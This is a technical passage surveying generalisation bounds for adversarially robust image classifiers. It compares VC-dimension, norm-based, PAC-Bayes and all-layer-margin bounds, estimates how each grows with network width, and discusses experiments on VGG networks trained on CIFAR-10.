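Xiao and colleagues' bound has the same form as the best comparable bound without an adversary, but it replaces $B$, the maximum length of an input, with $\tilde B$, the maximum length after the adversary has altered the input. For ℓ∞ balls of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, $\tilde B$ is at most $B + r\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10 with $r = 8/255$, the adversary adds at most about 1.7 to the length of an image, compared with a maximum length of 55 for an unaltered image. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalisation have nearly the same complexity.

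But the norms themselves usually depend on the width. ReLU networks are often initialised with independent normal weights of mean 0 and variance $2/w$. A $w \times w$ matrix of such weights has a spectral norm of about 2.8 at any large width and a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt{2w}$, and its absolute weights add up to about $1.13\,w^{3/2}$. The ratio $a_j/s_j$ therefore grows as $w^{3/2}$, so doubling the width requires eight times as many examples, although width appears explicitly in the formula only as $\log w$. The product of Frobenius norms is worse, because it grows as $w^{L/2}$. Training changes the weights, and a network with mostly negligible weights would have much smaller norms, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether training produces one.

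Xiao, Sun and Zhi-Quan Luo published another bound in 2023. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which studies how much a network's output changes when we add random noise to its weights. As *S2O* (2026) restates it, the bound has an explicit factor of $L\sqrt{w\log(Lw)}$ and combines the spectral and Frobenius norms. For the same random matrices, the norms contribute another factor of $\sqrt w$.

Chu bounds only the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity, so a bound on the adversarial complexity must also include the ordinary complexity. For a ReLU network, the difference is at most the perturbation budget $r$ times the product of the layers' norms, with no other dependence on width or depth. For a fixed $r$, this bound doesn't shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows, so Chu instead lets $r$ shrink as $n^{-1/d}$. In an example with the dimensions of GPT-3 and a billion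 examples, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.998, compared with 8.13 for the corresponding factor in the Frobenius bound. Both numbers exclude the product of the norms.

### All-layer margins

Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma proposed the all-layer margin in 2019 to avoid multiplying the norms of all layers. It measures how much we have to disturb the layers' outputs to cause a misclassification. Each disturbance is scaled relative to the size of the signal entering that layer, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

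For example, a chain of three neurons with weights 2, 0.5 and 3 maps the input 1 to the output 3. A disturbance of $-0.5$ in the second layer cancels that layer's signal and reduces the output to zero. No smaller combination of disturbances does this, so the all-layer margin is 0.5, the smallest of the three weights.

Wei and Ma bound robust error using the smallest all-layer margin in the ball around each training example. If these margins are all positive, the bound depends on the average of their inverse squares and on a sum of complexity terms, one for each layer. The bound has no explicit exponential growth with depth, but width can still affect it through the norms and the margins. The bound is also hard to evaluate for a real network, because a search for the smallest margin may miss the worst perturbation and so give a value that is too low.

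The table compares the main bounds. The last column shows how the network term grows with width at a fixed depth, ignoring logarithmic factors, for random weights as above. Squaring this growth gives the growth in the number of examples needed.

| Method | What it assumes | What it bounds | Explicit width and depth | Growth with width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial VC dimension | ReLU network, ℓ∞ balls, $d \leq w$ | robust gap | $Lw^{3/2}$ | $w^{3/2}$ |
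| VC dimension with margins | ℓ∞-distance network, $d \leq w$ | robust error, from training margins | $Lw$ | $w$ |
| Frobenius norms, as published | limits on the norms | robust error, from margins under attack | $w\sqrt{L\log L}$ | $w^{1+L/2}$ |
| Frobenius norms in a logarithm | limits on the norms | the same | $w\sqrt L$, and $\sqrt L$ from the logarithm | $w$ |
| Spectral norms and absolute weights | limits on the norms | the same | only $\log(dw)$ | $w^{3/2}$ |
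| PAC-Bayes | margins under attack | the same | $L\sqrt{w\log(Lw)}$ | $w$ |
| All-layer margin | positive all-layer margins under attack | robust error | a sum over layers | depends on the margins |

(The second row doesn't depend on the random weights, since the architecture itself is 1-Lipschitz.)

### Do the norms explain the gap?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it rises and falls with the actual generalisation gap. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* tests this on 88 trained networks. Adversarial training consistently leads to a larger product of norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training. This is consistent with adversarially trained networks also generalising worse on unaltered images. For VGG-19, the gap on these images is 26.34% after adversarial training and 10.45% after ordinary training.

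The larger robust gap of 58.90% is harder to explain in this way, because it belongs to the same network as the gap of 26.34% and the weight norms are therefore identical. The paper attributes the difference between the gaps to the other factors in the bound, which grow with $r$. But for pixel values between 0 and 1, replacing $B$ by $B+r$ raises the bound by only about 3% at $r = 8/255$. The explicit factor $w$ makes the robust bound much larger than the ordinary one, but the two bounds come from different proofs, and the result of Xiao and colleagues suggests that most of the difference between them is an artefact of those proofs. Smaller margins under attack are a more plausible explanation for the larger gap.

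The experiments with weight decay, which penalises large weights, are better evidence that norms matter. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, weight decay reduced both the product of the norms and the robust gap. Stronger weight decay reduced the gap further but also raised the training error. At a strength of 0.009, VGG-16 had 90% error on both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Part of the reduction therefore comes from fitting the training data less well.

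The norms poorly predict how depth affects the robust gap. In the CIFAR-10 graphs, their product increases from roughly $10^9$–$10^{10}$ for VGG-11 to roughly $10^{13}$–$10^{15}$ for VGG-19. The robust gap can't have grown by a similar factor, because it can't exceed 1.

### Bounds below 1

For ordinary test error, some bounds for large networks are non-vacuous, meaning that they fall below 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a bound that combines PAC-Bayes theory with compression of the network and is below 1 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. It also cites a 2024 paper by Waleed Mustafa and colleagues, whose title refers to non-vacuous bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks. A stochastic network draws its weights at random each time it classifies an input, so a guarantee for it doesn't automatically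 apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

By contrast, the width and depth bounds above are at least a hundred times too large for VGG-19, even ignoring constant factors. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* says that finding norm-based bounds tight enough for practical use is an open problem, with or without an adversary.
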